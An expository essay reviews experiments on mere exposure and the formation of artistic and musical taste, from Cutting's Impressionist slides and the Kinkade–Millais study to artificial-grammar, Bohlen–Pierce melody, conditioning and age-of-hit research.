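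Cutting showed the pairs to 166 students for about eight seconds each and asked which picture they liked better. They chose the more often reproduced picture 59 per cent of the time, and the preference was stronger when the two pictures differed more in how often they were reproduced. The students said they recognised fewer than 3 per cent of the pictures, and recognition did not predict which ones they liked. A small group of lecturers and graduate students, who recognised far more of the pictures, chose the more often reproduced one 57 per cent of the time.

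These correlations raise the same problem as Zajonc's roses. Publishers may reproduce some paintings more because they are better, and students may like them for the same reason. To test this, Cutting showed 24 of the pairs to children aged six to nine, who chose the more common picture 51 per cent of the time, no more than chance. He argued that children have seen little art, so the adults' preference must come from exposure. But the children may also have been poor judges of painting. They seemed to like bright colours, and their choices bore no relation to the adults'.

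Something besides exposure seems to have affected preferences in Cutting's study. The students and the group of lecturers and graduates judged the same 25 pairs, and their preferences correlated at .84. Squaring that figure shows that the groups shared about 70 per cent of the variation between pairs. Reproduction counts explained only about 30 per cent of the variation in the students' preferences across all the pairs. Cutting found that brightness, colour, complexity and how typically Impressionist a picture looked did not explain people's choices. The quality of the paintings or their subjects could explain some of the remaining agreement.

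### Showing the neglected paintings in class

Cutting's last experiment is better evidence because he controlled how often students saw each picture. At the start of each of 21 lectures in a perception course, he showed 12 or 13 slides for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the course, he showed the less reproduced picture in each of 51 pairs four times and the more reproduced one once.

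At the next lecture, 116 students chose between the pictures in each pair. They chose the more reproduced picture 48 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for students in the first experiment, who saw the same pairs. In 41 pairs, the more reproduced picture was chosen less often than in the first experiment.

The paintings were the same in both years, so a difference in quality can't explain the change. The effect also lasted longer than most laboratory experiments can show, since students chose 12 to 84 days after seeing the slides. However, Cutting compared students from different years instead of assigning them to groups at random. Students who had watched unexplained slides for weeks may also have guessed what he was testing. The neglected picture always appeared more often than its partner, so its advantage could come from relative exposure, as in Mrkva and Van Boven's experiments.

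Three extra showings, or about six seconds of viewing, moved preferences by nine percentage points. A lifetime of exposure through books, posters and museums had raised the students' preference for the more common pictures only seven points above an even split. The most likely reason for the difference is that most students had seen few of these paintings before, which fits how few they recognised.

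If Zajonc's logarithmic curve applies, extra showings should have the largest effect on the rarest pictures. But preferences shifted by 9.2 points in the pairs that books reproduced least and by 9.0 points in the others. Perhaps the library counts are a poor measure of what these students had seen, or perhaps both sets of pictures were still on the steep part of the curve, where four showings make a large difference.

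Cutting believes that exposure inside and outside the classroom accounts for all of these results. His evidence shows that students did not judge by quality alone, but quality may still have influenced them. A student could prefer the better painting in most pairs and still lean towards the one she had seen more.

### How a canon keeps its place

Cutting concluded that exposure helps maintain an artistic canon, the set of works that a culture holds in high esteem. Museums, authors and publishers keep showing the public the same pictures, and the public comes to like them. People then visit the museums and buy the books, which encourages curators and publishers to show those pictures again. Curators and publishers need not intend this, and the cycle gives them little reason to find out whether a neglected painting would have been as popular.

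Caillebotte's bequest shows how hard it is to separate the effects of this cycle from those of good judgment. Officials argued over it for years before the state took 38 works and refused the rest. Some art historians think it chose the best ones. Works from the collection that now hang in the Musée d'Orsay in Paris appear about 50 times on average in Cornell's books, and those that went elsewhere about 10 times. Students preferred the Orsay works to the paintings they were paired with 53 per cent of the time, and the other works 42 per cent of the time.

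After Cutting adjusted for how often books reproduced each picture, being in the Orsay made no difference to how much people liked it. This fits his view that the museum's promotion made people like its pictures. But the same adjustment would hide good judgment by the officials. If they had picked the better paintings, and publishers had reproduced those for their quality, the reproduction counts would already reflect most of the difference in quality.

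Cutting does not claim that exposure decides which works enter the canon. More than a decade later, in *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, he listed other influences, including early purchases by collectors, early entry into a museum and continued publicity from art historians. He also said that quality probably matters, but he had left it out of his theory because he didn't know how to measure it.

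### Millais and Kinkade

All of Cutting's paintings were by respected artists, so his experiments could not show what happens when people repeatedly see bad art. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) tested whether exposure makes people like any image more, or only affects which they prefer among equally good paintings.

The experimenters chose landscapes by John Everett Millais, a nineteenth-century English painter, as the good art. They chose paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American who called himself the "Painter of Light", as the bad art. One reviewer called Kinkade's work "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, more than 100 of its students took part. Midway through their classes, one group saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times, while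 a control group saw none. Both groups then rated how much they liked every painting.

Exposure made the students like Kinkade's paintings less. The university reported that their liking for Millais's paintings rose, whereas Meskin, Moore and colleagues, in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, say only that it did not fall. If it stayed the same, the experiment gives evidence that exposure can make people like bad art less, but not that it can make them like good art more.

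Meskin and colleagues concluded that the effect of exposure depends on artistic value. On this view, seeing a painting again gives viewers another chance to notice what is in it, and in Kinkade's case they notice faults. Meskin later summarized the finding more cautiously in *Bad Art*, writing that exposure to bad art "may decrease" liking for it.

### Other reasons to tire of Kinkade

If Kinkade's paintings are simple, the two-factor theory predicts that the students would tire of them sooner. In Bornstein's review, six of nine published experiments found a stronger exposure effect for complex items than for simple ones. But with paintings, Berlyne found in 1970 that people preferred complex abstract works, while Zajonc and his colleagues found in 1972 that people preferred simpler ones.

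Boredom would also have had to set in very early, because the students saw each painting at most five times. In Szpunar and colleagues' study, people who listened closely to orchestral excerpts still liked them more after eight hearings than before. The students could have tired of Kinkade's paintings faster if they saw several that looked alike, because each new one would have felt like a repeat. An experimenter could test for boredom by asking for ratings after one, two and three showings. If liking rose before it fell, boredom would be a better explanation than students gradually noticing faults.

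Repetition may also strengthen whatever opinion people already have. Philip Brickman and his colleagues reported in 1972 that repeated exposure to abstract paintings could raise or lower liking, depending on whether the first response was favourable. Mrkva and Van Boven also expect exposure to make opinions more extreme. If the Leeds students disliked Kinkade's paintings at first, exposure could have lowered their ratings whether or not the paintings were bad.

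These explanations make different predictions about paintings and people that the Leeds experiment did not separate.

| Explanation | People who like Kinkade at first | Good paintings that people dislike at first | Bad paintings that are complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| People notice quality | Liking falls | Liking rises | Liking falls |
| Simple pictures become boring | Liking falls | Depends on how complex they are | Liking falls late, if at all |
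| Opinions become more extreme | Liking rises | Liking falls | Depends on the first opinion |

People who like Kinkade would make the most useful test, because noticing quality and strengthening an opinion should push their ratings in opposite directions.

Cutting's main criticism is that Meskin and colleagues tested only one bad artist, Kinkade, and one good one, Millais. The two painters also differ in century and style, and Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* reports that more of the students had heard of Millais. Any of these differences might have changed how students responded to repetition. Testing more students would not help, because it would only measure the difference between the same two painters more precisely.

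Cutting proposed testing at least two good artists and two bad ones, all from the same period, and looking for similar results within each pair. This would make it less likely that a difference between good and bad art arose by chance. Suppose quality has no effect, and each artist's paintings are equally likely to gain or lose liking when people see them repeatedly. With one artist of each kind, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the good artist gains and the bad one loses. With two of each, the chance that both good artists gain and both bad ones lose is 1 in 16, and with three of each it is 1 in 64. Cutting was still willing to accept that exposure might work differently for good and bad art.

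In 2013, while running online follow-ups with other artists, Meskin and colleagues expected to use Armen Eloyan's paintings as bad art. Critics say his paint seems to go straight from the tube to the canvas. But after a while the paintings, in their words, "grew on us", and they found some of them smart or funny. They dropped Eloyan from the experiment, reasoning that repeated exposure should have made them like bad paintings less.

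If researchers remove an artist from the bad category because repeated viewing made them like his work, they bias the experiment, even though the decision is honest. The remaining bad artists are more likely to be ones whose work people like less with exposure, so the selection would partly produce the result. Researchers could avoid this by having independent critics sort the artists before anyone had seen the paintings repeatedly.

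Meskin and colleagues also suggest using repeated exposure as a rough test of whether art is good, but the test would be unreliable. People rated Zajonc's invented words more highly with repetition, though the words had no artistic merit to discover. Szpunar and colleagues' orchestral excerpts would pass or fail depending on how many times the researchers played them.

### Looking at paintings and thinking about them

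Meskin and colleagues were deciding whether to use Eloyan's paintings, so they presumably thought about what was wrong with them and perhaps argued about it. Claus-Christian Carbon and Helmut Leder had already developed a method for studying this kind of attention, the repeated evaluation technique. People rate how much they like a set of things, answer many questions about each one, then rate their liking again.

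Belke, Leder and Carbon (2015), in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, used the technique to compare two kinds of portrait. The fluent portraits, by painters such as Leonardo and Manet, were easy to understand. The challenging ones, by painters such as Picasso and Klee, were more unusual and harder to interpret. In the first experiment, 48 people rated ten portraits from 1 to 7. Half of them then judged each portrait on 20 scales. The other half looked attentively at each portrait 20 times without answering any questions, for 2.9 seconds each time, which was the average time the first half spent on each judgment.

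The second experiment cut the viewing time to half a second, and the third repeated the questions with different portraits. Belke and colleagues divided people by their knowledge of art and found the clearest results among those who knew less.

| What people did between the two ratings | Fluent portraits, before and after | Challenging portraits, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Answered 20 questions about each | 4.30, 4.42 | 2.72, 3.78 |
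| Looked 20 times for 2.9 seconds | 4.02, 4.22 | 3.00, 2.90 |
| Looked 20 times for half a second | 4.04, 4.30 | 3.06, 3.27 |
| Answered 20 questions about each, with new portraits | 4.43, 4.13 | 2.48, 3.25 |

These viewers' liking for the challenging portraits rose by about a point when they answered questions and hardly changed when they only looked. Viewing times in the first experiment matched, so extra viewing time can't explain the difference. Belke and colleagues think that people enjoy working out what a difficult picture means, and that the questions prompted them to try. There was less to work out in the fluent portraits, so the questions added little.

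People may also have inferred from the questions what they should value. Someone asked whether a distorted face is expressive may decide that the painter wanted expressiveness, and raise her rating. This would still be a kind of learning, but it would come partly from the questionnaire. An experimenter could test this by asking some people only neutral questions, such as which colours a portrait contained.

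The groups were also small, with about 12 people in each row of the table. Belke and colleagues found no mere exposure effect in the half-second condition, but both averages in that row rose by about 0.2, as did those of viewers who knew more about art. A real effect of that size would be easy to miss with 24 people, so the result is weak evidence that looking has no effect, though it is better evidence that answering questions has a larger effect than looking.

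The portrait results also make boredom and hardened opinions weaker explanations for the fall in liking for Kinkade's paintings. People disliked the challenging portraits at first, but their liking barely changed after 20 silent viewings, which counts against the idea that exposure always strengthens an unfavourable opinion. People who only looked at the fluent portraits did not tire of them either, although they saw them about four times as often as the Leeds students saw any painting. Neither explanation can be ruled out, because Kinkade's landscapes differ from famous portraits in many ways.

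All the portraits were by recognised artists, so the experiments cannot show whether close attention improves people's judgment or simply makes them like difficult pictures more. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same 20 questions about bad paintings. If people came to like those more too, the effort of interpreting a picture would be making them like it regardless of its quality.

### What training changes

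In Belke and colleagues' first experiment, viewers who knew more about art liked the challenging portraits more after simply looking at them, with the average rising from 3.68 to 4.08. Belke and colleagues suggest that these viewers interpreted the portraits without a questionnaire to prompt them. They report no reliable gain among knowledgeable viewers who answered the questions, but that average rose by nearly as much, from 3.57 to 3.92, so the two conditions probably had similar effects on knowledgeable viewers.

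Short courses seem to have less influence. Van Paasschen, Bacci and Melcher (2015), in *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, asked 20 art experts and 40 novices to rate 150 portraits and abstract works, first in a laboratory and then in a museum several days later. Half of the novices received a brief introduction to the styles and their history before the museum visit, but it changed their preferences only slightly. Experts rated the works as more beautiful and wanted them more than novices did, though both groups found them similarly pleasant and exciting. The experts may have developed these judgments through years of training, or they may have chosen careers in art because they already enjoyed it.

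Art history courses did not change the pattern in Cutting's first experiment either. Students with and without such a course chose the more reproduced picture equally often, 59 per cent of the time, although those who had taken at least two courses recognised about 12 per cent of the pictures and everyone else recognised under 2 per cent. If students preferred the more reproduced pictures because they saw their quality, and the courses had taught them to see it better, those who had studied art should have shown a stronger preference. However, only 27 students had taken a course, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

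Familiarity also seems to matter less when people have other reasons for a judgment. Van Paasschen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred the Van Gogh paintings that were more familiar to them. This preference weakened when they had longer to look, and when the experimenters told them the paintings were fakes.

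## How liking spreads from one work to a formula

Cutting's students came to prefer paintings that he had shown them in class, but he did not test whether they also came to like Impressionist paintings they had never seen. A record company would want to know, because most of what it sells next year will be new work that follows a formula that different singers can use, such as a love ballad with a quiet verse, a loud chorus and a late change of key.

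Suppose the woman's radio station adds a new song in the same style as her old one, and she likes it immediately. The old song may have taught her how such songs go, so she can follow the new one. This is rule learning, and it would work even if she had heard the old song alone in a dull week. Or the style may remind her of the summer when she first heard the old song among friends. This is evaluative conditioning, which would work even for a style with no rules to learn, as long as she heard it alongside something pleasant. Or songs of this kind may have kept turning out better than she expected, so she now looks for more of them. This is reinforcement, which requires the earlier songs themselves to have pleased her.

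### An artificial grammar

Psychologists study rule learning with artificial grammars, which are small sets of rules for putting letters in order. Participants have never seen the rules before, so the experimenter controls everything they learn about them. In the invented grammar below, every string starts at position A and follows one rule at a time until it reaches "stop".

| Position | Write | Then go to |
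|---|---|---|
| A | M | B |
| A | T | C |
| B | R | B again |
| B | V | C |
| C | T | B |
| C | X | stop |

Writing M, R, V and X in turn gives the legal string MRVX. The rules also allow MVX, MRRVX, TTVX and TTRVX. MVRX has the same letters as MRVX but is illegal, because V leads to position C and no rule there allows an R.

The structural mere exposure effect is a greater liking for new items that obey the same rules as items met before. To test for it, an experimenter shows people "legal" strings, which obey a set of hidden rules, several times and asks them only to look. She then shows them new strings, half of them legal, and asks how much they like each one. Afterwards she tells them about the rules and asks which strings obey them. A control group rates the same strings without the earlier exposure, in case the legal ones simply look nicer. The effect is present if the exposed group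 prefers the new legal strings to the new illegal ones and the control group does not.

In *Implicit Learning and Generalization of the "Mere Exposure" Effect*, Gordon and Holyoak (1983) reported what they believed was the first demonstration that the effect of exposure spreads to new items that follow the same rules. They showed people 16 strings that followed a set of rules, on four slides, each shown five times for about ten seconds. One group tried to memorise the strings and heard about the rules before rating anything. Another group only looked at the strings, and rated new ones before hearing about the rules.

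| Group | New legal strings (1 to 7) | New illegal strings (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised strings (46 people) | 4.52 | 4.03 |
| Only looked (36 people) | 4.29 | 3.89 |
| No exposure (22 people) | 3.54 | 3.67 |

People who only looked rated illegal strings 0.22 points higher than people with no exposure did, and legal strings 0.75 points higher. Some of the increase therefore applied to letter strings in general, but most was specific to strings that followed the grammar. Each group took part in a single session, so something peculiar to that session could have raised or lowered all of the group's ratings, but it would not explain why the same people preferred legal strings to illegal ones.

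### Rules or familiar fragments

People might like new legal strings without having learned any rules, because legal strings contain familiar pairs of letters. Suppose someone has seen MVX, MRRVX, TTVX and TTRVX. The new string TVX is illegal, since no rule at position C allows a V, but she has seen both TV and VX. MVTVX is legal but contains VT, which she has never seen. She should prefer TVX if she goes by familiar pairs and MVTVX if she has learned the rules.

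Folia and Petersson (2014), in *Implicit structured sequence learning*, independently varied whether strings were legal and how familiar their fragments were. Before any exposure, 32 Dutch students in a brain scanner said whether they liked or disliked each string in a set. On each of five days, they saw 100 legal strings and retyped them from memory, without feedback. They then judged a new set in the scanner.

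| New strings | Liked on day 1 | Liked on day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, common fragments | 53% | 73% |
| Legal, rare fragments | 45% | 62% |
| Illegal, common fragments | 51% | 41% |
| Illegal, rare fragments | 48% | 34% |

On day 5, legality raised a string's chance of approval by an average of 30 percentage points, and common fragments raised it by 9. On day 1, legality made no difference. Fragments therefore explain part of the effect but not most of it. The table cannot show whether legal strings became more attractive or illegal ones less so, because people who must answer "like" or "dislike" tend to use both answers about equally often.

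By day 5, illegal strings also produced more activity than legal ones in frontal regions on both sides of the brain, including Broca's area, which helps process the grammar of real languages. This difference was absent on day 1, so the exposure must have produced it. Folia and Petersson also report that the basal ganglia, which they associate with learning that people cannot put into words, were active during the judgments. The medial temporal lobes, which support deliberate remembering, were less active than in a simple comparison task. The researchers take this as support for the view that the students relied on implicit knowledge, but the support is weak because the medial temporal lobes behaved much the same on day 1, when the students had nothing to remember. The scans are better evidence that the brain had come to register broken rules than of why people like strings that follow the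 rules.

### How far the liking reaches

Some works follow a formula more closely than others, and Gordon and Holyoak's second experiment measured how this kind of difference affects liking, using grids of 100 blue and orange squares. They made two standard patterns at random and produced variations by switching the colour of some squares. Twenty people saw the two standards, one 40 times and the other 20 times. Another twenty saw only variations, 40 of one standard and 20 of the other. Everyone then rated versions with 0, 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent of the squares switched.

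In both groups, liking fell steadily as the patterns moved away from the standard. People who had seen only variations liked the standard, on first seeing it, as much as people who had looked at it repeatedly. If songs work the same way, a listener who knows forty ballads could like a perfectly typical forty-first as much as if she had heard it many times.

The effect is fragile, however. Gordon and Holyoak found no exposure effect in a preliminary study with a single standard, and the spread of liking disappeared when people had to rate many more than ten patterns.

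Learning the rules behind something does not always make people like it. In 2004 Diane Zizak and Arthur Reber varied how familiar people already were with the symbols of a grammar. People learned the rules in every case. With highly familiar characters, they also preferred new strings that obeyed the rules. With moderately familiar symbols, they preferred only the strings they had already seen, and with very unfamiliar symbols they showed neither preference. When other experimenters changed the surface form of the strings between exposure and test, people could still pick out the strings that obeyed the rules but no longer preferred them. A listener may likewise recognise a formula in an unfamiliar sound without enjoying it more.

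An hour in a laboratory may also be too short for liking to spread. *Structure transfer and consolidation in visual implicit learning* reports that when people learned a visual pattern without realising it, the pattern at first made it harder to learn new material with the same structure, but helped after a night's sleep. Although the experiment measured learning rather than liking, it suggests that testing people straight after exposure could miss some of the spread.

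Repetition may even increase liking for things of a different kind from those repeated. Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc (2000), in *Subliminal Mere Exposure*, flashed Chinese characters at students for five thousandths of a second each, too briefly to identify. Some students got 25 different characters and others got five characters five times each. Those who got repeats reported a better mood, averaging 3.67 against 3.21 on a five-point scale from sad to happy. In a second experiment, students who got repeats gave higher ratings both to new items of the same kind and to items of a different kind, such as polygons after characters.

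Monahan and colleagues conclude that repetition produces a diffuse good feeling that attaches to whatever people look at next. This could explain why even illegal strings gained a little in Gordon and Holyoak's experiment. It also means that a higher rating for a new song in a familiar style is not enough to show that people like the style. Experimenters also need ratings of an unrelated song for comparison. But the mood result relies on exposures that people could not see, and de Zilva and colleagues found no gain in liking for unseen items when they checked awareness after every exposure.

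### Melodies in an unfamiliar scale

Adults have absorbed the rules of their own music since childhood, so it is hard to observe how a musical taste begins. Psyche Loui and her collaborators therefore composed melodies in the Bohlen–Pierce scale, which almost nobody has heard. Western scales repeat at the octave, where the frequency of a note doubles, and divide it into 12 equal steps. The Bohlen–Pierce scale, as Loui describes it in *New Music System Reveals Spectral Contribution to Statistical Learning*, repeats where the frequency triples and divides that interval into 13 equal steps, each raising the frequency by about 8.8 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent for a Western semitone. Steps 0, 6 and 10 have frequencies close to the ratio 3:5:7 and form a chord.

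The melodies follow a grammar with chords in place of positions. A note can repeat, move to another note of the same chord or move on to the next chord. In Loui's experiment, students heard 400 such melodies of eight notes each in half an hour. Before and after, they listened to a short melody in the scale followed by a single note, and rated how well the note fitted the melody. Their later ratings more closely matched how often each note had occurred in what they heard. Students who sat in silence instead did not improve. The experiment did not measure whether anyone liked the music.

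In *Learning and liking an artificial musical system*, Loui and Wessel (2008) measured both learning and liking. They kept the total number of plays almost constant and varied how many different melodies people heard.

| Exposure | Total plays | Recognised the melodies | Generalised to new legal melodies | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 melodies, 27 times each | 405 | Yes | Yes | None |
| 10 melodies, 40 times each | 400 | Yes, more accurately | No | For the repeated melodies |

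The people who learned the grammar did not prefer music that followed it, and those who developed a preference had not learned the grammar well enough to apply it. People seem to have learned the rules from variety and developed the liking through repetition. Research with words also suggests that variety matters for learning rules. In *Repeated Exposure to Exemplars Does Not Enhance Implicit Learning*, Neil and Higham found that repeating the same examples did not help people learn the rule behind them, although theories of implicit learning predict that it should.

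Loui, Wessel and Hudson Kam (2010), in *Humans Rapidly Learn Grammatical Structure in a New Musical Scale*, found both learning and liking after 25 to 30 minutes of listening, but listeners again preferred repeated melodies. Later experiments that altered the scale's note sequences or tuning suggest that learning and liking can each occur without the other. When the sequences included only some of the possible transitions, listeners failed to learn the grammar but still came to like what they heard. When the notes no longer formed simple frequency ratios, listeners learned the grammar but formed no preferences.

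The largest project of this kind, *Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward*, included nine studies with 1,185 adults. People liked melodies more when they had heard them more often and when the melodies followed the structure they had just learned. Notes that broke listeners' predictions had a greater effect on liking in the melodies people had heard more often, and American and Chinese listeners responded similarly, according to PsyPost's *Psychological and neurobiological foundations of musical pleasure illuminated by new research*. These results tie liking to learned structure more closely than the earlier experiments did, but the increase in liking was still for melodies people had heard before.

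Liking seems to spread to new pieces when people already know the notes. Experimenters played people tunes in a Western scale whose second half turned the first half upside down, so that a rise of two notes became a fall of two notes. When people later heard new tunes, they gave higher liking ratings to those that followed this rule, although they could not pick them out when asked to. This fits Zizak and Reber's finding that liking spreads along rules when the symbols are familiar. If so, listeners would need to get used to the sounds of a style before they could enjoy new pieces for following its rules.

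Psychologists also disagree about how fast people pick up the rules of a new scale. Sauvé, Satkunarajah and Zendel, in *Tracking the emergence of a pitch hierarchy using an artificial grammar*, found no learning after half an hour and concluded that people need longer exposure. In *Melodic contour supersedes short-term statistical learning in expressive accentuation*, 96 per cent of participants could tell melodies that followed the rules from those that broke them after a short exposure, but the researchers had designed the rules to be easy and used the ordinary pitches of Western instruments.

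### Liking by association

To test evaluative conditioning, an experimenter chooses paintings that people feel neutral about and randomly pairs each one with either pleasant or unpleasant photographs. People then rate the paintings without the photographs. Every painting has appeared equally often, so mere exposure affects both sets equally, and any difference between their ratings must come from the pairing.

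Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans*, combined 214 studies and found that people rated items paired with pleasant things an average of 0.52 standard deviations higher than items paired with unpleasant things. With a difference that size, a random rating from the pleasant set would be higher than one from the unpleasant set about 64 per cent of the time. Bornstein's average for mere exposure implies almost the same advantage, and publication bias may have enlarged both averages.

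The best-known musical example is an experiment by Gerald Gorn (1982). He told 244 students that an advertising agency was choosing music for a pen commercial. He then showed them a slide of a light blue or beige pen while music played for a minute. Some heard songs from the film *Grease*, which students liked, and others heard classical Indian music, which they did not. Gorn then let them take a pen as thanks. The colour on the slide was chosen by 79 per cent of those who had heard the liked music and 30 per cent of those who had heard the disliked music.

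James Kellaris and Anthony Cox ran three experiments in 1989 that reduced the chance of students guessing the purpose, and found no effect. In 2016, Ivar Vermeulen and Camiel Beukeboom tested people one at a time so that they could not copy each other, and reported evidence for the effect. A small effect remains possible, but the size of the original one is hard to believe for one minute of music. Conditioning also depends on existing taste. Gorn used Indian classical music as the disliked music, and an audience that had grown up with it might have taken the other pen.

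Whether conditioned liking spreads to a whole category depends on what people associate with the pleasant experience. Mandy Hütter, Florian Kutzner and Klaus Fiedler reported in 2014 that when items sharing a feature appeared with pleasant material, people also came to prefer new items with that feature. By the same process, a woman who hears bossa nova only at a friend's dinner parties could come to like bossa nova songs that are new to her. Her liking might depend only on the features that let her recognize the style, and she might not follow the music any better than before.

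Psychologists dispute whether conditioning works on people who do not notice the pairing. If conditioning forms automatic links between two things, noticing should matter little. If people instead reason, perhaps loosely, that something shown with pleasant things is probably good, they need to notice the pairing. Hofmann and colleagues found larger effects among people who were aware of the pairings, and when the pleasant or unpleasant material was visible rather than shown too briefly to see.

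Michael Olson and Russell Fazio reported conditioning without awareness in 2001. Their participants watched a stream of images for particular targets while pairs of other images went by. In 2021 Tal Moran and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,478 people. They found a small effect when they excluded aware participants using the original criterion, but none using three other criteria. As with unseen exposures, the result depends on how well experimenters identify the people who noticed.

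### Returning to what turned out well

In reinforcement, the pleasure comes from the work itself and changes what the person expects of others like it. Suppose a man expects a free jazz concert to be worth 2 out of 10 and enjoys it as a 6. The surprise raises what he expects of the next one, and he is more likely to go. If later concerts are also worth a 6, the surprise shrinks until he expects a 6 and his expectation stops changing. Simulations of changing audiences represent this process with an equation. Psychologists call the gap between the enjoyment he expected and what he got a reward prediction error. It differs from the surprise of an unexpected note, since a predictable song can be far better than he expected.

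The clearest musical evidence comes from *Musical reward prediction errors engage the nucleus accumbens and motivate learning*, by Benjamin Gold and colleagues (2019). People in a brain scanner chose between arbitrary cues that led, with different probabilities, to consonant or dissonant music. They learned to choose the cues more likely to lead to consonant music, which they preferred. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, tracked the difference between what they expected and what they heard.

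Music can therefore reinforce a choice, but the experiment does not show that reinforcement changes taste. People already preferred consonance and learned where to find it. Similarly, a listener may return to a playlist more often because she has learned that it reliably supplies songs she already enjoys, without coming to like the style any more than before.

The pleasure of predicting correctly might help people stay with music they find hard. *Atonal Music* (Mencke, Omigie and colleagues, 2019) discusses music that abandons keys and so gives listeners little basis for predicting what comes next. It proposes that a correct prediction feels especially good in such music because the listener senses that her understanding is improving. This agrees with the finding that people preferred expected chords when they were unsure what would come. It might also explain why a small group of devoted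 listeners enjoys music that most people avoid, though the paper also credits an open personality, repeated exposure and the habit of approaching the music as art. The paper offers this account as a proposal for research.

There is little human evidence that reinforcement produces lasting changes in artistic taste. Most experiments last an hour or so and measure choices between options whose value people can already judge. A stronger test would give two groups of newcomers to a style the same number of pieces, starting one group with the pieces that experienced listeners enjoy most and the other with average ones. Months later, the researchers would record what both groups chose to hear and how they rated pieces they had not heard before. No such experiment seems to exist.

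### Typical songs and repetitive lyrics

If liking spreads to a formula, songs that follow one closely should do well. Charts offer a lot of data on this, all of it correlational. In *The Power of Repetition* (2015), Joseph Nunes, Andrea Ordanini and Francesca Valsesia compared songs that reached number one on the American singles chart between 1958 and 2012 with songs that stayed near the bottom. The more repetitive a song's lyrics, the more likely it was to have reached number one. They attribute this to processing fluency, since repeated words are easier to take in.

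Repetitive lyrics make a song resemble itself, but songs that closely resemble other songs seem to do less well. Noah Askin and Michael Mauskapf (2017), in *What Makes Popular Culture Popular?*, studied nearly 27,000 charting songs and found that those that sounded somewhat different from other songs on the chart around the same time did better than those that sounded very similar. Jonah Berger and Grant Packard (2018), in *Are Atypical Things More Popular?*, found that songs with lyrics unusual for their genre tended to rank higher, though not in every genre.

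These results are compatible with Gordon and Holyoak's finding that people prefer the most typical pattern. Record companies and radio stations have already filtered every song on a chart, so the data leave out most songs that were too strange to sell. Within that narrow range, a slightly unusual song may stand out. Companies also complicate the comparison by spending more to promote songs they expect to succeed. Imitation distorts it too, because a successful song becomes more typical as others copy it.

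First names provide better evidence, because no company promotes them and parents choose them freely. Berger and colleagues (2012), in *From Karen to Katie*, used more than a century of American records and found that a name was more likely to become popular when names with similar sounds had recently been popular. They found similar effects when hurricanes, whose names don't depend on parents' tastes, made certain sounds common in the news. The hurricane result comes close to an experiment on whether liking spreads to a formula, because the names that gained popularity were different from the name people kept hearing. But a name is much simpler than a song, and parents choose it for many reasons besides its sound.

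### Tiring of a formula

The same study of names found that when a sound became too popular, parents were less likely to choose names containing it. They may have tired of the sound, or they may have wanted their child to be less like everyone else's. A parent who isn't bored with "Kaitlyn" could still avoid "Katelyn" because many other children have that name.

Laboratory evidence on tiring of a style is scarce. In Szpunar and colleagues' orchestral experiment, close listeners tired of the most repeated excerpts but still liked others of the same kind in the same session, so at least part of their boredom was specific to the repeated excerpts.

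On Berlyne's theory, people who see a pattern often enough should find it too familiar and come to prefer a moderate variation. In Gordon and Holyoak's experiment with grids, people still liked the original pattern best after as many as 40 exposures, and this preference was stronger for the pattern they had seen more often. Gordon and Holyoak did not consider this a complete test, because it covered few levels of exposure and complexity. All 60 exposures also took only five minutes. Madison and Schiölde's month of daily listening can't settle the question either, because their excerpts came from several styles and nobody heard one formula over and over.

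A direct test would play music to three groups for the same length of time. One group would hear a single song 40 times, another would hear 40 different songs written to the same formula, and the third would hear 40 songs in assorted styles. All three would then rate two new songs, one that follows the formula and one that does not. If people tire of formulas, the group that heard the 40 formula songs should rate the new formula song lower than the group that heard assorted styles does, but should not rate the other new song lower.

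People may also tire more slowly when they notice the differences between works. In *Reducing Satiation*, Joseph Redden (2008) had people eat 22 jelly beans one after another. Those who saw each bean's flavour on a screen tired of them more slowly than those who saw only that it was another jelly bean. Likewise, someone who thinks of a playlist as "more techno" may get bored sooner than a friend who knows the producers and can tell the tracks apart.

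## Tastes acquired over months and years

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or less, and even Cutting's slide experiment ran for only a university term. Schubert and colleagues distinguish preference, a person's liking for one piece over another, from taste, the overall, longer-lasting pattern of those preferences. Because taste takes years to form, researchers have mostly studied it by comparing people who grew up at different times, in different places or with different training. A few have run trials in which people listened to an unfamiliar genre for several weeks.

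### Music from one's youth

Holbrook and Schindler (1989), in *Some Exploratory Findings on the Development of Musical Tastes*, asked 108 people to rate hit songs from different years. For each rating, they calculated the listener's age when the song was a hit. Someone born in 1970 would have been 16 for a hit of 1986 and −10 for a hit of 1960. Average liking followed an inverted U that peaked at about age 24. The curve falls after that because people gave lower ratings to songs that came out when they were older, not because of tedium.

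Researchers repeated the test in the United States in February 2019 with 1,036 adults aged 18 to 84, who rated excerpts from 34 Top 10 hits, one for every second year from 1950 to 2016. The age at the peak depended on the curve the researchers fitted. It was 10 with a parabola, 17.6 with a cubic curve, which can be asymmetrical, and 16.8 with a pair of straight lines. They preferred 16.8 because the parabola fitted badly near the peak.

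Jan Hemming's 2013 German replication shows the same sensitivity. FORRT's *Some Exploratory Findings on the Development of Musical Tastes*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a mixed outcome with a peak at 17.36. According to the 2019 survey paper, Hemming's figure was 8.59 and rose to 19.23 after a reanalysis addressed Holbrook and Schindler's objections to his statistics. These data can't place the peak much more precisely than the teens or early twenties.

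The effect is moderate. On the cubic curve from the 2019 survey, a song that was a hit when the listener was 17 scores about 0.18 standard deviations above average, and one from when the listener was 50 scores about 0.26 below. The gap is a little smaller than Bornstein's average for mere exposure. The curve describes groups better than individuals, since only 13 per cent of the listeners showed a statistically reliable rise and fall, though 34 ratings per listener is a small number for detecting one.

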